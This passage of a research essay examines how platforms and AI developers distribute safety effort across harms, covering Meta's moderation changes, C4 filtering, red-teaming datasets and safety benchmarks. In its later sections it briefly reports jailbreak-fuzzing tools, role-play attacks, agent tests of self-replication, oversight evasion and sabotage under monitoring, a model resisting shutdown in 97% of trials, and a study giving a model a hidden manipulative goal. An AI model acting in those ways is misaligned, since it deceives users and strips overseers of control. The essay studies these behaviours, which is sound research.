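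Platforms also report their decisions poorly. Tessa and colleagues found that TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never filled in any of the optional fields that could explain a decision. On average, platforms still placed about 41% of decisions in the vague category for the scope of the service, down from 43% in the first months. X reported that people made nearly all its decisions and that every decision came without delay, which is implausible. Some platforms recorded decisions dated before the post they concerned. Platforms may therefore have responded to elections in ways that these records don't show.

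### Meta's change of priorities in 2025

In January 2025 Meta reduced its automated enforcement to make fewer mistakes. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 had been wrong. According to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, Zuckerberg said that filters would concentrate on "illegal and high-severity violations". For less severe ones, Meta would wait for someone to report the post. Meta would also require much higher confidence before its filters removed anything.

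The announced basis for these priorities was severity, but the demand for more confidence may still have favoured harms that are cheap to label. Suppose a classifier gives a picture a 99% confidence score for banned nudity and a comment an 80% score for bullying. If the threshold for removal rises from 70% to 90%, the picture is still removed but the comment stays up. Applying the same threshold to every harm can therefore reduce protection most where labels depend on context.

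Comparing bullying with nudity is useful here because bullying depends much more on context. Social Media Today reported that Meta's action against bullying fell steeply in the second quarter of 2025, and that Meta detected a smaller share of it before users reported it. The table shows the prevalence of both harms on Facebook in four periods. Its sources are Meta's reports for early 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), and two reports from 2026, the later of which is Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

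| Period | Bullying and harassment | Nudity and sexual activity |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | Rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% | Largely unchanged |
| July to September 2025 | Rose, largely because of new reviewer training and workflows | Rose, largely for the same reason |
| October to December 2025 | Largely unchanged | Largely unchanged |
| January to June 2026 | Largely unchanged | Fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% |

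The early figures are weak evidence that moderation of bullying suffered more. The rise was only about one view in 10,000, and Meta attributed it to a spike in bullying posts in March. Because the official prevalence figure restricts what counts as bullying, it would also barely move if the change mainly let through insults that only the target would recognise.

Measured prevalence depends on the people who label the samples. In the last quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta said that changes to reviewer training and workflows had caused the rise, and that actual prevalence had not increased. Such changes could apparently raise the measured amount of harm by about half, even for one of the cheapest labels.

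Two other facts about the change count against label cost as the main explanation. First, Meta also acted on much less spam, which is very cheap to label. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reports that spam removals halved, from 730 million to 366 million in a quarter, though a drop in spamming could explain part of the fall. Second, Meta continued to hide bullying from teenagers proactively. An insult costs the same to label whether the reader is 15 or 35, so Meta must have had another reason to treat teenagers differently, most obviously that bullying harms them more.

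Politics probably mattered too. Social Media Today describes the new approach as closer to the Trump administration's expectations. Meta also rewrote its hate speech rules to allow some posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people. In the first quarter of 2025, it acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content on Facebook, the fewest since 2018. Because the rules and the enforcement changed together, the drop doesn't show what effect either change would have had alone.

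In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published counts of abuse aimed at US lawmakers on Meta's platforms before and after the change. It counted a rise in hateful comments from 6,900 to more than 30,000, and in bullying and harassment from 15,700 to 39,900 (Ynetnews, *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*). Meta responded that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not increased during 2025 (The Star, *Watchdog*, 2026).

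Both claims can be true, because abuse can multiply on politicians' pages and still make up a tiny part of what billions of people see. Some of the comments may also no longer count as hateful under Meta's new rules. The increase doesn't establish that the change caused the abuse, since raw counts also rise when political anger grows or people write more comments. But it does show that a low average can hide a harm that falls heavily on a small group.

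### AI moderators

While narrowing its automated enforcement, Meta was testing large language models that could make difficult labels cheaper. By early 2025 it had trained some on its rules and reported that they were beginning to outperform people in certain areas. It also used them to clear harmless posts from reviewers' queues, leaving reviewers more time for posts likely to break the rules. In a later test, the models were better than both Meta's existing software and its human reviewers at spotting accounts that impersonated celebrities.

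Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a gradual move to AI-first enforcement. Meta says it will switch only where a model has consistently done better than the existing system in its tests. The new models cover the languages of 98% of people online, while the old systems covered around 80 languages. They can also interpret slang, code words and emoji that vary by region. If they work as well as Meta claims, they largely solve the shortage of training data that Rosen described in 2018. Meta is also cutting its use of outside moderators, according to EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale*, and considers AI better suited to work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content.

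Meta has published results for three kinds of harm:

- **Sexual solicitation:** the models caught more than twice as much as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes.
- **Stolen passwords:** one system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick users into revealing their login details, none of which any review team had caught before.
- **Impersonation:** user reports of fake accounts posing as well-known people fell by 80%.

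Labeling impersonation and scams takes more context than labeling nudity, so these results show AI making some fairly expensive labels cheap. But an investigator can still settle both kinds of case by finding out who runs the account or where a link leads. Meta gives no such results for bullying, where the right label may depend on whether the people involved are friends or share a private joke.

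The first half of 2026 is consistent with this difference. Nudity on Facebook fell, which Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in enforcement, while bullying stayed about the same. The models may be better at recognising nudity. But Meta had also decided to wait for users to report less severe violations, so it may have chosen not to use a model that could find more bullying. How Meta ranks posts for human review could have a similar effect. Meta says it considers how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely the post is to break the rules. An ambiguous insult would rank low on likelihood even if it hurt its target as much as an obvious one.

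Meta also reports its precision, the share of removals that were correct. At the end of June 2026 it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Precision is a useful check on wrongful removals. Like the proactive rate, though, it leaves out the harmful posts that the company missed, so a platform that removed only the most obvious violations could score close to 100%.

In March 2026 Meta announced that its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence. One of those reports showed the fall in nudity, so part of that fall may come from the new way of measuring. If similar models both remove posts and label the sample, Meta may also miss the violations those models overlook. A developer runs the same risk when it uses Perspective both to filter training text and to grade the finished model.

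## What red-teaming and safety training datasets contain

Social media platforms mostly act on harmful content after someone has posted it. Chatbot developers can act earlier, by training and testing their models on collected examples of harm. Developers and academic researchers have released many of these collections, so anyone can count how many examples concern each harm. Mitigation effort here means the number of examples or datasets, not the money spent on them.

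### The word list behind C4

The cheapest way to label documents is to have a program discard any that contain a banned word, so that nobody has to read them. Researchers at Google used this method to filter the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a collection of English web pages from April 2019 on which they trained language models. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares C4 with an otherwise identical version that kept the documents containing banned words.

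C4's list was originally made to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words, and it includes "porn", "sex" and slurs against gay and Black people. Filtering with it removed 8% of the documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of the text (from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion). The removed documents were on average more than three times as long as the others, probably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word.

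Many of the removed documents had little to do with sex. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of them by topic, and only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law or politics. Documents that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than those that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a sample the researchers read, 36% of the removed documents mentioning "gay" and 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

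The researchers also used a model trained on tweets to estimate the dialect of each document. The list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. Some of this gap may be circular, because the words that lead the model to label a document as African American English may also be on the list. Even so, the list removes the writing of people who ordinarily use those words. After filtering, only 0.07% of C4's documents were in African American English.

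A word list also lets through hateful text that contains none of its words, such as innuendo about a neighbour's religion. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, found that Common Crawl, the web archive from which C4 comes, contains hate speech and sexually explicit material even after filtering.

C4's creators could have filtered for a different harm at the same cost. *What Are They Filtering Out?* compares several filters on web pages from August 2024. The words from C4's list that matched most often were sexual, while the top matches from a list of hate terms included "slave" and "blacks". Either list costs almost nothing to apply, so the cost of running a filter doesn't explain the choice between them. The cost of a trustworthy label might explain it, since the hate list also matched "married to" and "of white", which are innocent in most sentences. Toxicity classifiers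 also differ in what they target. One classifier in the comparison flagged only 36% of the sentences that another had flagged. A developer who chooses a cheap filter therefore also chooses which harm to remove, perhaps without noticing.

### Topics that attackers chose

For Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming dataset, Ganguli and colleagues asked 324 US crowdworkers to get chatbots to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". They suggested a few topics but didn't define harm, and they encouraged workers to stay within their own tolerance for upsetting material. The workers made 38,961 attacks, but about 50 workers made roughly 80% of them, so the dataset largely reflects what those workers thought to try.

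The reviewers who judged the sample of 1,000 transcripts also gave each one up to two of 20 topic tags. The researchers had drawn up the tags from published lists of harms, companies' moderation rules and the 100 most harmful conversations. The five most common were:

- discrimination and injustice
- hate speech and offensive language
- violence and incitement
- non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying or cheating
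- bullying and harassment

Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation, terrorism and animal abuse were less common. Reviewers often used the tag "other", so the list of tags did not cover everything the workers tried.

This order doesn't match label cost well. Readers often disagree about whether a reply is discriminatory, which can depend on context, whereas a request for help with child abuse is usually obvious. The instructions allowed workers to avoid topics they found distressing, and they may have skipped child abuse and self-harm for that reason.

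The effort of writing an attack probably mattered more than the effort of labeling it. Most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, so they earned more per hour by working fast. Some reused a template that asked for an insulting term for a given group, beginning with a given letter. With 20 groups and 26 letters, the template gives 520 attacks with little thought. Workers also had to compare two replies at every turn, and insults are quick to judge, so easy labeling may have added to the template's appeal, though the data can't separate the two effects.

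The format of the task also excluded harms that develop slowly. Most conversations lasted one to four turns, and the worker rated the result at the end, so nobody could have recorded a user coming to depend on the chatbot. Other gaps were unrelated to the length of the conversations. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for malicious code, although the models' training data included some code. The released data also lacks role-play attacks that Anthropic's staff found to work, such as asking the chatbot to imitate an abusive internet forum.

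### Ten older datasets in 44 categories

One dataset could be unusual, but *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi et al., 2024) covers ten older ones. It used GPT-4 to sort their prompts into 44 categories of potentially unsafe request and found large imbalances, with about three times as many prompts on fraud as on self-harm. The table shows the categories the paper singles out. The last column is a rough judgement, not a measurement.

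| Category | Representation | What it takes to recognise a harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| System intrusion | Over-represented | Very little, for a guide to getting past someone's login checks |
| Fraud | Over-represented | Very little, for a letter announcing a fake lottery win |
| Sexual content | Over-represented | Very little |
| Social stereotypes | Over-represented | Often context, and a view on contested norms |
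| Self-harm | Under-represented | Very little for a direct request, more for a veiled one |
| Animal-related crimes | Under-represented | Sometimes outside knowledge, for example that lilies are poisonous to cats |
| Privacy violations | Under-represented | Very little, for a request for someone's telephone number |

If label cost determined these numbers, self-harm would be near the top and stereotypes near the bottom. Severity doesn't explain the order either, because self-harm can be fatal yet isn't near the top. Xie and colleagues describe the over-represented categories as those "perceived as more prevalent", so the explanation may be prevalence, or at least the dataset builders' impression of it. They don't test this against records of what users ask. The totals also depend on which datasets are largest, since a set of 2,000 prompts counts for as much as twenty sets of 100.

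Another reason label cost is a weak explanation is that these datasets mostly test whether a model refuses, and labelling whether it complied takes about the same work for fraud as for self-harm. Xie and colleagues trained a small model on human judgements to apply this label, and it agreed with people more than 80% of the time. One pass through their test took the model about ten seconds on a single chip.

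The gap also took little work to close. Xie and colleagues built a balanced set with ten prompts in each category, writing new ones where the older data ran short, so they needed at most ten new prompts for self-harm. A researcher can write that many in an afternoon, so the gap has probably lasted because nobody counted the prompts or because people preferred not to write ones about self-harm.

However, Xie and colleagues derived their 44 categories from the same ten datasets they audited, adding new ones when a prompt didn't fit, so the audit would miss any harm absent from all ten. Merging categories can also hide a harm that one dataset did include. Do-Not-Answer, one of the ten, has a class for harms from interaction between people and chatbots. The merged list has no equivalent, and its nearest entries concern medical advice and unhealthy behaviour.

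Nearly all the categories involve a request that a model could refuse, and the woman writing about her sister never makes one. Label cost may help explain why the datasets leave out harms visible only in outcomes, but it explains little about why they include more of some harms than others.

### How old choices reach new datasets

Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyPrompts*, reviewed 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. The share that took some or all of their material from older datasets rose from 23.3% of the 43 published in 2023 to 57.6% of the 59 published in 2024. QHarm, for example, comes entirely from prompts that crowdworkers wrote to provoke harmful replies from Anthropic's models. The tastes of a few prolific crowdworkers can thus influence tests that others publish years later.

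Reusing a published dataset saves money. Ganguli and colleagues put the cost of their crowdworkers at $60,000 or more, or at least $1.50 per attack, and estimate that engineering and computing made the total at least ten times higher. A university group that can't afford this can download the dataset for free.

Whether gaps inherited from older datasets last depends on what prompts people add. Suppose 4% of prompts should be about self-harm, the older data have 1%, and each new dataset takes half its prompts from the one before. If 4% of the newly written prompts are about self-harm, the overall share rises to 2.5% in the first new dataset, 3.25% in the second, and about 3.6% in the third, so inheritance delays the correction by a few rounds. But if the older data have no prompts about a harm and nobody writes any, its share stays at zero in every later dataset.

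Language coverage is a lasting gap. Röttger and colleagues found that 113 of the 144 datasets, or 78.5%, were in English only. Ten were in Chinese only, and Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French had one dataset each. One multilingual dataset covers 106 languages, but its prompts were machine-translated from English. Machine translation is cheap, but it carries over the English writers' idea of what is harmful, so the translated prompts won't include an insult that exists only in Hindi. Label cost may contribute to the gap, because a team needs readers who know the language. Geography may also contribute, since most of the organisations that publish many of these datasets are in the United States.

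Few of the datasets contain natural conversations. About half are handwritten, in most cases by the researchers themselves. A growing number test jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Röttger and colleagues point out that such prompts may resemble what a sophisticated attacker writes, but not how a vulnerable person uses a chatbot without any bad intent. Emotional dependence develops through the second kind of use, so even a very large collection of jailbreaks would contain little about it.

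Social bias is a diffuse harm that received early attention in the review. Of the 25 datasets published between 2018 and 2021, 14 tested for social bias, 13 of them for gender bias. Researchers can write test sentences for bias cheaply by filling in templates. HolisticBias combines 26 templates with about 600 descriptions of people to produce 459,800 test cases. A program can then compare the model's responses across groups. The attention to bias therefore fits a version of the claim in which effort depends on the whole cost of a measurement, including writing the test items, rather than on whether any single reply can be labelled.

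### Whether machine-written data widen coverage

Language models have made it almost free to write the text in these datasets. Of the 102 datasets from 2023 and 2024 that Röttger and colleagues found, 21 consist entirely of text generated by models, usually by a version of GPT-3.5. If crowdworkers wrote too many insults because insults are easy to think of, a model that can write about anything should help cover a wider range of harms.

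The range of topics in a dataset seems to depend less on who writes the prompts than on the list of harms that people draw up beforehand. According to the overview by Xie and colleagues, an OpenAI model wrote the 200 questions in HarmfulQ, which has a single category, toxicity. The 939 prompts in Do-Not-Answer cover 61 types of risk. GPT-4 wrote them, and people then edited and filtered them. SALAD-Bench combines older data with text from a model whose safety training the benchmark's creators had removed. It has 21,000 items in 65 categories, and one of its main groups is harm to human autonomy.

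Maini and colleagues generated refusals from the worst web text in 2025, and such data also leaves out harms that don't make a web page look dangerous. Ding, Zheng and colleagues found in *RedTopic* (2025) that automated red teaming, in which one model attacks another, can also drift towards topics where it succeeds easily.

Some harms are visible only in what later happens to users, and generating more text doesn't provide that information. A model could write 10,000 conversations between a lonely user and a chatbot in about an hour, but the user is invented, so there are no outcomes to observe. Once a trial has identified a harmful style of reply, though, a model can generate as many examples of it as the developer wants.

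### Training sets, test sets and private data

A gap in a test set means a failure goes unnoticed. A gap in a training set may do less damage if the model extends what it learned about one harm to another, or more if nobody tests for the missing harm. Researchers created 112 of the 144 open datasets for evaluation only, while just six consist of good replies written for training.

In a training set, the reply that the model learns to prefer matters more than the topic of the prompt. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* audits a preference dataset that Anthropic released in 2022 and that people have since used to train more than 200 models. The attacks in it fall into ten groups, most of them about racism, violence, sex or crime. The auditors read 4,200 replies to these attacks that crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the chatbot declined or explained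 why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless because the chatbot had failed, for example by misunderstanding the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and the worker had chosen them because the alternative was worse.

The exact shares are uncertain because only one auditor read each reply, but the cause is clear. Choosing the less harmful of two replies is quick, but it doesn't establish that the chosen reply is good. Counting the dataset's examples by topic would show thousands about racism, but not that many of them teach a model to prefer mild racism to severe racism, or a confused reply to either.

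The auditors then trained three small, older models on the data. One of them, GPT-2 Large, refused 61% of unsafe prompts after training on the full dataset, compared with less than 1% after training on the helpful conversations alone. It also refused 34% of safe prompts, up from 0.1%, including 92% of those containing "African American" and 30% of those containing "young". The test counted phrases such as "I'm sorry" as refusals, so some of these refusals were probably the confused replies that the model had learned to imitate.

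When the auditors removed every training prompt that named an identity group, GPT-2's refusals of safe prompts fell to 23%. The attacks mentioned some groups, such as Muslims and Jews, more often than the helpful conversations did, and the models seem to have learned to associate those names with danger. Heavy coverage of a harm can hurt the people it is supposed to protect, much as the word list used to filter C4 removed text by and about gay people.

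Open datasets are weak evidence of what developers do in private. Universities and non-profit organisations, working without companies, produced 69 of the 144 datasets, and companies working alone produced 30, so the collection reflects academic interests at least as much as commercial ones. Röttger and colleagues also examined 29 releases of leading models up to July 2024. Developers reported safety results for 16 of them, and for 11 of those they used private data that they did not describe. Filters on training text are also hard to inspect. *What Are They Filtering Out?* lists ten models or model families, including Claude and GPT-4, whose reports mention no filter for harmful text. The report on Google's Gemma mentions one but describes it only in general terms.

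Private data could differ from public data in either direction. Developers can draw on real user conversations, which academics mostly lack and which contain far more ordinary loneliness than a red-teaming exercise does. A count of open datasets would miss both a company's training set built from those conversations and a private collection made up mostly of insults.

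## What safety benchmarks cover

Developers and outsiders mostly notice the failures that benchmarks test for. Several research teams have counted how many benchmarks or test questions cover each harm. They use these counts to measure mitigation effort, regardless of what each benchmark or question cost.

### The review of 210 benchmarks

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) sorted 210 benchmarks by whether testers are aware of a risk and whether they understand it. They classed 170 (81%) as covering known and understood risks. These test for documented failures with fixed prompts, such as a list of old jailbreaks or template sentences that check for bias. Another 33 look for new forms of an expected risk. GPTFuzz, for example, automatically varies jailbreak prompts to find new ones that work. Five test for problems that specialists have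 documented but safety testers mostly overlook, such as models performing worse on data unlike their training data. Only two look for behaviour that nobody had predicted.

This sorting depends on how a benchmark looks for failures, not on what it costs to judge them, so a known risk can still be expensive to label. AIR-Bench 2024, a test built from government regulations and company policies, is in the known group, yet it covers automated decision-making, one of the subjects on which Vishnubhotla and colleagues found model judges least consistent. GPTFuzz is outside the known group, although its judge only has to decide whether the model complied. The 81% figure therefore shows that most benchmarks look for failures people have already seen, but it is weak evidence about label cost.

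In 143 of the benchmarks in the review (68%), the model answers a single prompt with no further conversation, and one reply takes less time to read than a long conversation. In 166 (79%), the main or only result is a pass or fail rate. Pass-or-fail labels are easier to make reliable, as Ganguli and colleagues found when they reduced their ratings to yes or no.

Pass or fail rates don't measure how severe a failure is. A model that fails five tests in a hundred by being rude gets the same score as one that fails five by encouraging self-harm. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

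Yu and colleagues write that most benchmarks use predefined prompts "optimized for ease of measurement". They inferred this motive from the designs and didn't ask the designers. The benchmarks would look much the same if researchers were just reusing older datasets.

The percentages are also approximate. One author coded each benchmark, another checked the result, and they settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers stopped adding benchmarks when new batches revealed no new patterns, which is a good way to find every common flaw but doesn't give a random sample. Their search only found papers with "benchmark" in the title or abstract, so it would miss a four-week trial measuring loneliness, even if the trial revealed a lot about a chatbot's safety.

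### A wider search

For *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (2024), Rauh, Marchal and colleagues searched for evaluations of any kind, including user studies and red teaming, and found more than 200 from 2018 to December 2023. Of these, 95 concerned toxic text or the misrepresentation of social groups. Even this coverage was narrow, since 23% of the 95 measured whether a model associates occupations with men or women. This was partly because researchers had adapted two tests of how well a model works out whom a pronoun refers to.

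Evaluations of harm to human autonomy were scarce. This category includes exploiting people's psychological vulnerabilities, so it is closely related to emotional dependence. The search accepted user studies, so a rule excluding them can't explain the scarcity.

Two other gaps fit the claim about cheap labels less well. Few evaluations covered malicious use, although a reader can easily recognise a request for a fraudulent letter. Only four evaluations examined audio output, and none examined video. Yet a slur is almost as easy to recognise in speech as in writing, and developers already had systems that generated convincing speech and music. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues suggest that text received more attention because language models spread so quickly.

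Rauh, Marchal and colleagues also point out that AI practitioners know and prefer automated benchmarks. Familiarity and cost are hard to separate as reasons for this preference. A computer scientist may choose an automated benchmark because a user study would take months, or because they never learned how to run one. If the reason is lack of training, cheaper labels would change little, and hiring psychologists might change more. The researchers recommend bringing in such outside expertise but acknowledge that it takes time and money to set up.

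### Weighting failures by how often people ask

A benchmark with equal numbers of prompts on hate speech and sexual content treats them as equally common, but users ask for some harmful things far more often than others. Yu and colleagues propose an adjustment:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The refusal rate is the share of a benchmark's harmful requests that the model declines. Prevalence is the share of real users' queries that fall into the same category. If 2% of queries ask for something harmful and the model refuses 90% of such requests, then 0.2% of all queries are harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse.

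The paper applies the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, using refusal rates from AIR-Bench 2024 and prevalences from WildChat, a collection of about a million real interactions with chatbots. For two of the four categories, the results in the paper's main text don't match the formula. For violence and extremism, the printed refusal rate of 0.806 and prevalence of 0.0079 give 0.194 × 0.0079, or about 0.0015, but the printed result is 0.0115. For sexual content, the inputs give 0.152 × 0.0593, or about 0.0090, but the printed result is 0.0012.

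The refusal rates in the paper's appendix are 0.806 for sexual content and 0.848 for violence, so the main text has swapped both the refusal rates and the results of the two categories. The table shows all three versions as unrefused requests per 100,000 queries.

| Category | Share of queries | Printed result | Recalculated from the printed inputs | Recalculated with the appendix's refusal rates |
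|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 1,150 | 153 | 120 |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 120 | 901 | 1,150 |

The error reverses the order of the two largest categories. By the appendix's figures, unrefused sexual requests are nearly ten times as common as violent ones, about 170 times as common as hateful ones, and about 1,000 times as common as those about self-harm.

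This weakens the view that developers pay too much attention to sexual content merely because it is easy to recognise. Prevalence is a serious alternative explanation for that attention, because a developer who knew nothing about label costs and looked only at how often each kind of request gets through would still start with sexual content.

Prevalence alone doesn't show that the effort is justified, though, because adding severity could reverse the ranking again. By these figures, sexual content and self-harm would do equal total damage if an unrefused request about self-harm did about 1,000 times as much damage as a sexual one. That is possible, because a bad reply about self-harm can contribute to a death, while many sexual requests may come from adults who want a story.

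The formula also multiplies two numbers from different sets of requests. Claude 3 Haiku refused 81% of AIR-Bench's sexual prompts, but it may refuse a very different share of those that users actually type. AIR-Bench counts an ambiguous reply as a failure to refuse, so some of the 1,150 replies may have been harmless. Yu and colleagues also warn that WildChat may not be representative, and they present the figures as rough orders of magnitude.

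The paper also accounts for severity, using copyright as an example. It multiplies the 0.6% of copyright attacks that succeed against GPT-4 Turbo by the share of queries that are jailbreaks (about 1%), the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit (about 0.2%), 3.65 million queries a year and typical damages of $31,591. The expected cost is roughly $10,000 a year for a platform with 1,000 daily users. This calculation is possible because courts have awarded damages for copyright infringement for decades, whereas nobody has comparable figures for lost skills or friendships.

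Emotional dependence doesn't fit the formula because it needn't involve any request to refuse. Researchers can instead estimate directly how often a worrying pattern occurs. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for reality distortion in about 76 per 100,000 conversations, a rate that would fall between violence and hate in the table. The comparison is loose because it compares conversations with single queries and newer models with an old one, but it suggests that some harms without a refusal rate are at least as common as some that have one.

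### Bench-2-CoP and its empty categories

The European Union's AI Act comes with a Code of Practice for developers of the most capable models. The Code lists 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies that could contribute to large-scale harm. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) asked how many benchmark questions test for each. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify 194,955 questions. On a sample of 597 questions that experts had also classified, Gemini agreed closely with the experts, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

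On average across the benchmarks, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. A question could count towards more than one category. Only 31 questions tested for skill at cyberattacks, and 17 for knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. No questions tested whether an AI system could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research, all of which could lead to people losing control of it.

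These results sound alarming, but they come from only six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 115,700 | Knowledge of 57 academic and professional subjects |
| BBQ | 58,492 | Social bias |
| CommonsenseQA | 10,962 | Common sense |
| Big Bench Hard | 6,511 | Difficult reasoning tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | Expert knowledge |
| TruthfulQA | 790 | Common falsehoods |

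Only two of the six benchmarks, BBQ and TruthfulQA, focus on a harm, so there is little reason to expect the other four to test for self-replication. Prandi and colleagues chose five of the six from a list of benchmarks that major developers report using. They left out a test on the same list from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, although they knew that OpenAI and Anthropic both used it. Their count of 17 weapons questions therefore excludes that test.

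Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that developers also commission specialised tests, often confidential, from groups such as METR and Apollo. They argue that regulators can't rely on unpublished tests. That is reasonable, but a lack of public evidence doesn't show that developers neglect these risks.

The figure for hallucination also needs careful interpretation. Most of the questions in that category came from MMLU, because the judge treated a wrong answer to an exam question as a hallucination. Exam questions have an answer key, so labelling a reply costs almost nothing. But MMLU is meant to measure what models know, so its size is poor evidence of how much effort goes into reducing false statements.

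Counting questions can also exaggerate coverage, as it does for manipulation. Under the paper's method, 88.2% of all questions relate to the risk of harmful manipulation. Nearly all of these are about hallucination or bias, which the paper treats as components of manipulation. Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, concern a model's ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive.

### Specialised tests of AI agents

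Researchers have built tests for two of the three empty categories. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) surveys 40 benchmarks for agents, AI systems that can act through tools such as a web browser or a command line. Six of the 40 focus on autonomy and human control. RepliBench has 86 tasks that test skills an agent would need to copy itself to other computers, such as stealing its own model weights. AgentMisalignment tests whether agents avoid oversight, and SHADE-Arena tests whether they can carry out sabotage while another system monitors them. In a test with more than 100,000 trials across 13 models, xAI's Grok 4 resisted being shut down 97% of the time.

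None of the six covers automated AI research. The survey leaves out benchmarks that measure only how well an agent performs, so it would not include a test of research skill.

Severe harms can have cheap labels too. In 28 of the 40 benchmarks, fixed rules decide whether the agent behaved safely. A program can check whether a file still exists or whether the agent called a forbidden tool. Most of the cost is in building the environment where the agent acts, and testers save money there as well, with 34 of the benchmarks using simple isolated settings and only five using more realistic ones. Counting only the work of judging as label cost therefore understates what these tests cost. A test of self-replication, for example, is expensive if the environment is counted, even though a program does the judging.

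The gaps don't follow label cost closely either. Nine benchmarks focus on harms from several agents interacting, such as price-fixing, which can be hard to detect. One of them, Colosseum, found that a model judge alone was not enough to identify collusion. No benchmark focuses mainly on robustness, which includes whether an agent stays safe when a user rewords the same task, though a tester could check that cheaply by running the task with both wordings and comparing the results. Researchers may have chosen to study collusion because they found it more interesting.

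How safe a model appears also depends on the benchmark. Li, Fung and colleagues ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks and found almost no agreement between the rankings. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.10. Some disagreement is natural because the four benchmarks cover different risks. But a developer who chose the cheapest benchmark could easily get a different ranking from one who chose the most realistic.

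### New benchmarks for diffuse harms

Since these reviews, researchers have published more tests for harms that build up over time or depend on the user's reaction, including several for sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three existing benchmarks to track sycophancy through a model's training. One measures how often a model drops a correct answer when the user objects, another how often it agrees with the user's opinions, and the third how far it protects the user's self-image. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) also measures how many turns of pressure a model withstands in a debate before it changes sides. *FIGS* (2026) introduces a benchmark of longer conversations, in which model judges apply a written rubric meant to distinguish sycophancy from ordinary empathy.

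All of these tests score what the model writes. When a model abandons a correct answer, the harm is almost entirely visible in the text, because the user is left with a wrong answer, but the harm from too much emotional validation depends on how it affects the person. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues gives some reason for concern, but it doesn't show how much a ten-point rise in a model's score on one of these benchmarks would change people's satisfaction with their social lives.

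Dependence is harder to test for without a human user. According to *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), the existing measures of AI dependence are questionnaires that ask users whether they agree with statements such as "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots". A benchmark of written prompts has no user to ask, so its designers have to decide what dependence looks like in a conversation. Long conversations and affectionate language are not enough to show it, and Sharma and colleagues' instructions for labelling dependence exclude both unless there are other signs.

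In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled signs of dependence separately from evidence of harm in 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of the companion services Replika and Character.AI. They excluded conversations that were only role-play. Signs of dependence include repeatedly seeking comfort and deferring to the chatbot on important decisions. Harm means a bad consequence that shows in the conversation, such as withdrawal from other people.

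At least one sign of dependence appeared in 63.2% of the conversations (about 72), but evidence of harm appeared in only 10.5% (about 12). Even if all 12 harmful conversations contained a sign, five out of six conversations with a sign would show no harm. A benchmark that treated every sign as a harm would greatly overstate the visible harm. The true number of harmful cases could be higher, though, because users may not mention harms such as having stopped seeing friends. Volunteers donated the conversations, and people with more troubling ones may have kept them private.

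These signs are becoming cheap to label. Openly available models detected 12 of the 14 kinds of behaviour satisfactorily in at least one set-up, although the examples of some kinds came from only a few users. Nguyen and colleagues recommend acting on signs that recur and combine rather than on a single message. That is easier in a live product that can follow a user over time than in a benchmark that scores replies one by one.

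The strongest evidence on whether signs in the text can stand in for harm comes from research on manipulation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants gave their opinion on a question about public policy, finance or health, then discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns. The model had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. The researchers instructed it to use manipulative techniques in one condition and gave it only the goal in another. A control group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

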